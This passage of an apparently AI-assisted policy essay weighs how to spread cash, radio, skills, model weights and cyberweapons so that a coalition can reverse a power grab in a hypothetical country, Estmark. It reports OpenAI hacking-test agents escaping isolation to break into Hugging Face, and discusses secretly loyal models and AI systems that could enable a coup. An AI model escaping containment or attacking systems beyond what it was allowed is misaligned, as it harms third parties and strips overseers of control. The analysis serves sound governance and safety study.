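North American electricity companies have run a similar exercise, GridEx, every two years since 2011 to rehearse combined cyber and physical attacks. They can usually assume the government wants to help. Estmark's participants would have to practise with the president's ministries working against them, and some would find that their emergency plan starts with a call to one of those ministries.

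The list of suppliers also needs updating between exercises. The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* reports that SpaceX bought Cursor, the maker of a popular AI coding tool, in August 2026. An office whose programmers used Cursor in July would have depended on SpaceX by September without changing supplier.

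## When does dispersal make other dangers worse?

Each organisation that keeps an asset out of the president's reach could also lose it, sell it or misuse it. Adding holders makes it harder for the president to capture all of them, but more likely that at least one will do one of these things. If robbers empty a provincial vault, the loss is limited to the value of the notes, but if a university loses a model that can break into hospital networks, criminals could use copies of it for years, in countries far from Estmark.

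### Four ways to hold a dangerous capability

Forethought argues for sharing dangerous capabilities with a few trusted bodies by weighing the risk of a coup against the risk of proliferation to terrorists, criminals or hostile states.

| Who has access | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low while the safeguards hold, but anyone who gets round them is the only one with the capability | Low while the safeguards hold |
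| One actor | Very high | Mostly theft from that actor |
| Several trusted actors | Lower, because each can watch and resist the others | Higher than with one, because thieves have more targets |
| Everyone | Low, because nobody has an exclusive advantage | High |

Forethought thinks most capabilities could be public with negligible risk, so the hard choice concerns only a few, such as hacking and weapons research. It doesn't specify how many holders "several" means, but a simple calculation suggests a small number if the president has a 30% chance of capturing each holder of a hacking model, each holder has a 2% chance a year of letting it leak, and all these events are independent.

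| Holders | Chance the president captures them all | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 9% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 18% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 87% |

The first few holders remove nearly all the risk of exclusive control, but each additional holder raises the risk of a leak. The sum of the two risks is lowest, at about 8.6%, with three or four holders. Someone who thought a coup was ten times as bad as a leak should still choose only five or six holders.

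If the holders shared a supplier, adding more of them would do little except increase the chance of a leak. A leak of model weights is harder to undo than a leak of a password, because the holder can change the password but can't take back copied weights.

### Dangerous capabilities and escaped agents in 2026

The evidence that AI can help attackers is strongest for hacking. In the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks and could find and exploit software flaws on its own. If a comparable model became public, a small group could attack an election office or a power grid with far fewer experts than it would need today. This could also make a coup easier, since someone trying to seize power could cause a blackout and then declare an emergency.

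The evidence is less clear for biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 governments back, says that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Failing to rule this out is weaker evidence than finding that the models would help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks resembling steps in making a virus. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, versus about 7% of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most individual steps, and newer models may help more.

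A holder can also lose control of its AI without a theft. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the website that hosts open models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

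Most organisations secure their computers less well than OpenAI does, so giving such agents to hundreds more organisations would probably lead to more escapes. But keeping the agents inside one well-funded company did not prevent this escape, and the victim was the first to make it public. If a single national project had run both the agents and the website they attacked, its director could have kept the escape secret.

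Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, and that the developers agreed, in an accord at the White House, to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Evaluators can spread knowledge of what a model can do without spreading the model. The accord is voluntary, so an executive planning a power grab could remove them, though their departure would at least warn everyone else.

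### One project or several?

Some people would merge the leading developers into one closely guarded project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Their usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts how a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a similar programme for AI in 2024. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought the question of state control to a wider public.

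Security is probably the best argument for merging AI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that one project would have fewer systems to defend and could get a government's strongest protection. But foreign spies would try harder to break in, and might start earlier. A large enough project could have more staff and buildings to attack than several smaller ones combined. A government could instead protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

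A merger would also end the race between Western companies. 80,000 Hours considers such competition a major reason to worry that developers will skimp on safety. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. But competition also gives companies that want to look responsible a reason to publish safety research and examine their rivals' systems. 80,000 Hours adds that the struggle to become the one remaining project could itself push powerful people to take greater risks.

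A single project might find it easier to pause than competing companies would, because each company would fear that the others were secretly carrying on. Pooling the West's chips might also extend its lead over China. If the lead grew from six months to nine, the project could spend three more months testing a dangerous model and still be ahead. But China might pool its own chips in response and cancel the gain, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause.

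The main argument against merging is that a plotter would need to capture only one organisation. The merged project would work closely with a government led by one president. Few outsiders could audit its models, and no competitor would force it to sell its best ones. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough. War on the Rocks compares the heads of AI companies, who can each decide to release a model that others later misuse, with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A merger could give both decisions to the same person.

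Public ownership would not remove this danger, though its form would matter. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning the two companies into agencies under congressional oversight and running their computing power as a utility, perhaps locally or regionally. Local utilities could help a restoring coalition if provinces actually controlled the machines. But a president who could dismiss the agencies' heads would control the models those machines ran. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that central control would lead to cronyism because companies would focus on pleasing politicians. As 80,000 Hours notes, oversight that stops company executives from seizing power may make it easier for officials to do so.

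Forethought is very uncertain, but guesses that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It also rejects the claim that rising costs make a merger inevitable, because a second project could enter the market and still cover its costs if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and accepts that someone more worried about that, or about world-ending weapons, might favour merging. Several projects look clearly better for reversing a power grab, because a coalition that lost access to one could turn to another.

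### Joint oversight

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes in detail how several democracies could oversee one project. Nine founding countries would hold encrypted pieces of the model weights, so that no country could take a model by itself. Half the computing power would be in the United States, and the rest in other founding countries.

Under the draft treaty, the United States would have 52% of the votes, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. A controller in Washington would therefore need the consent of at least five other founders. But ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so she could make them alone. The treaty's list of major decisions does not mention dividing up computing time,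 and a controller could use that power to leave the other members with too little.

Under the proposal, the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that disable the data centres. If one leader could use a switch alone, any of the nine could shut down AI that a coalition depended on. The proposal also mentions a safer version, in which each country owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

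Estmark would probably be outside the founding group. Countries "in good standing" could buy access to some models, but a country that launched a cyberattack on a member would lose that status. If the president attacked a neighbour that belonged to the project, the speaker could lose his access. Members would also promise not to train very large models without the project's approval, so he might have no independent model of similar strength to use instead.

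The proposal is tentative, and its author has since become more hesitant about it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any single state that created it.

### Several sellers, and access without weights

Forethought also suggests confining a central project to basic training and safety tests. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. This would help the speaker more if the companies had their own copies of the weights, because they could keep serving him after a controller captured the project, though their models would slowly go out of date. If they only resold access, they would all lose it at once. The companies' models would also share any secret loyalty in the original.

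For a market with several developers, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the models rivals bought would be about 11 months behind. Townhall proposes that developers use at least 75% of their computing power to serve customers rather than to improve their own AI. That might slow the leader, but developers could still cancel customers' access as easily as before.

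It may also be possible to make access hard to revoke without giving anyone usable weights. A developer could install sealed machines in a courthouse, at a university and across the border. Each would run a model, keep its weights encrypted, and need no outside connection or licence renewal. Judges could use the model but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the president could cut off their access only by seizing the machine.

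If sealing the machines cut each holder's chance of a leak from 2% to 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten holders would be 4.9% a year, less than the 5.9% for three holders of ordinary copies. But a thief with a good laboratory might still extract the weights. Repairs would also be difficult, because a developer that can install updates could use one to disable the model. The court could let the developer propose updates and require two judges in different towns to approve them.

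### Which assets are dangerous to spread?

The dangers of spreading an asset depend on how far the harm could travel and whether anyone could undo it.

| Asset | Main danger if many people hold it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Robbery, or wages for an armed group | Partly, and the loss is limited to the cash in the vault |
| Radio transmitters | False orders, or calls for violence | Police can seize a transmitter, but people may already have acted |
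| Practical skills | Sabotage by someone who knows the equipment | Usually, because colleagues have the same skills |
| Weights of the strongest models | Help with hacking or weapons once someone removes the safeguards | No, because nobody can recall the copies |
| Cyberweapons | Attacks on any computer with the same flaw | Only by repairing every such computer |

A cyberweapon can escape even from a single holder. In April 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. A month later, attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malware that infected computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many organisations had not installed it. Estmark's coalition should therefore share patches widely and avoid stockpiling attack tools in universities and town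 halls.

Radio is less dangerous than a cyberweapon but can still do terrible harm. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that one station's broadcasts accounted for about 10% of participation in the 1994 Rwandan genocide. Estmark could give every household a receiver while licensing only a few emergency transmitters, each needing two people from different institutions to switch it on.

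Dispersing skills usually creates a smaller and more local risk. In 2000 a man who had helped install a sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used stolen equipment to release about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. But he had to be near the pumps, police caught him, and other workers could restore the system. Training a second grid crew adds potential saboteurs, but it also adds people who can repair what a saboteur damages.

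### Who may declare that a reversal is justified?

Assets that would help the speaker remove a usurper could also help a defeated politician overthrow a lawful president. Suppose Estmark's president had won the election fairly and declared an emergency after a real cyberattack. An ambitious speaker could call the emergency a seizure of power, collect the cash and broadcast orders to the infantry, so somebody has to decide when the coalition may use its reserves.

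A court ruling would give soldiers and bankers a clear legal reason to act, but a president may already control the court. In March 2017 Venezuela's Supreme Court, which government allies dominated, took over the powers of the opposition-led parliament. It reversed most of this within days, after protests at home and abroad. Even an honest court may be too slow or unable to enforce its rulings.

A parliament can act faster, as South Korea's did in 2024, but only if its members can meet and the army respects their vote. In September 1993 Boris Yeltsin dissolved Russia's parliament. The Constitutional Court ruled against him and parliament voted to remove him, but most of the army's commanders eventually backed him, and on 4 October tanks shelled the parliament building.

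A court and a parliament acting together can make a coup look lawful. In June 2009 the Honduran Supreme Court ordered the arrest of President Manuel Zelaya, who was pressing ahead with a vote on rewriting the constitution even though courts had blocked the vote. Soldiers seized him and flew him to Costa Rica, although the warrant did not authorise his exile. Congress replaced him the same day. The UN General Assembly condemned this as a coup and demanded his return.

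Recognition by several bodies worked better in the Gambia. President Yahya Jammeh lost the December 2016 election but refused to leave. The Supreme Court had too few judges to hear his challenge, and parliament extended his term by three months. But the electoral commission had declared his opponent, Adama Barrow, the winner, and neighbouring states, the African Union and the UN Security Council all recognised him. Jammeh left the country on 21 January 2017, two days after troops from neighbouring states crossed the border. It helped that he had publicly accepted defeat before changing his mind, and that his army did not fight.

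Respected figures can also endorse the overthrow of an elected leader. Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013 after huge protests against him. A senior judge, the country's leading Muslim cleric and the Coptic pope appeared alongside the general who announced the removal. The number of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to whether a reversal is lawful. An agreement made in advance on which institutions' endorsements count, and what facts those institutions must find, would be harder to manipulate.

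Suppose Estmark chose its supreme court, its parliament and a council of provincial governors. Plotters trying to overthrow a lawful president have a 20% chance of capturing each body, while a president who has seized power has a 40% chance of silencing each one. Again, each capture is independent.

| Bodies that must agree | Chance plotters can trigger a false reversal | Chance the coalition can trigger a genuine one |
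|---|---|---|
| Any one | 49% | 94% |
| Any two | 10% | 65% |
| All three | 0.8% | 22% |

Different assets need different rules. One body's declaration could be enough to release emergency wages or broadcast an appeal on the radio, since a mistake would be embarrassing but mostly repairable. Disabling military machines should require declarations from two bodies. A crisis vote should not release the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the release could not be undone.

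Using AI to enforce these declarations could make a captured court or committee far more dangerous. Forethought warns that if powerful AI systems always deferred to a committee's reading of the law, the committee could stage a coup. Courts lack that power today because soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed to be the legislature and executive too. Forethought considers training AI to predict what the committee would decide in good faith, but admits that this is hard to define. Letting AI interpret the law for itself could also be dangerous if it acted on an unforeseen loophole. In Estmark, a declaration could permit human officers to act but leave them free to refuse if the declaration was absurd.

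The people who declare a reversal should also have less to gain from it. Honduras's new president in 2009 had been the head of Congress, and the Egyptian general who announced Morsi's removal won the presidency the following year. Estmark could bar anyone who votes for a reversal from holding executive office until after the next election. It could also make the coalition's emergency powers lapse after 30 days unless parliament renews them. An ambitious speaker could ignore both rules, but that would give the infantry commander a clear reason to stop obeying him.
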